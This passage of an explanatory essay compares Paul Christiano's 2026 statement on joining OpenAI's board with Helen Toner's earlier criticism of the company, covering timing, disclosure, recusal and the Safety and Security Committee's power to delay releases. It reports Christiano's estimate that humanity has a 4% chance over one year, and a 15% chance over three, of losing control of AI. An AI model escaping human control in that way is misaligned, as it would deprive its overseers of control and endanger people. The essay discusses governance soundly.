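OpenAI has since appointed a director who criticised it as he joined. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, led OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. On 9 September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that most people could die if it happened.

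This warning is far graver than anything in Toner's comparison, which was about a commercial rush. Yet the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, praised Christiano in its announcement as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people who were ready to challenge prevailing assumptions.

Timing explains part of the difference. Christiano published his views as he was joining, so he could not have drawn on anything he learned as a director, though he knew OpenAI from his earlier job. Toner published hers two years into her term, and her colleagues do not seem to have expected it.

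The title of Christiano's statement discloses his connection with OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation also disclosed his job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. He would recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. When OpenAI appointed Toner in 2021, it mentioned her job at CSET but announced no comparable arrangement for her research.

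Christiano also avoided comparing OpenAI with a competitor. He wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that he hoped all the leading companies would strengthen their oversight. His statement gave researchers no reason to choose OpenAI over Anthropic, or the reverse.

OpenAI's own position had also changed. Christiano could cite a recent post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the dangers of AI systems rapidly improving themselves, and he wrote that many of the company's leaders shared this concern. He was repeating, in stronger terms, what some of his new colleagues had already said in public. In October 2023, by contrast, Altman was worried about a federal investigation, and Toner was criticising OpenAI's most successful product.

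Christiano also has more power to raise his concerns privately. He joined the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce risks and can halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had used its authority to delay releases. Christiano therefore has less reason to criticise a particular launch in public than Toner, who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

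Before they dismissed Altman, the directors had considered Christiano and three other AI safety researchers for the board. Toner testified that Altman stalled in those discussions and generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. Christiano's appointment does not show that OpenAI now accepts the kind of criticism it once objected to, because his statement is too different from Toner's paper. OpenAI's response would be a closer test if, after two years on the board, he published an article praising Anthropic for holding back a model when OpenAI had rushed out its own.
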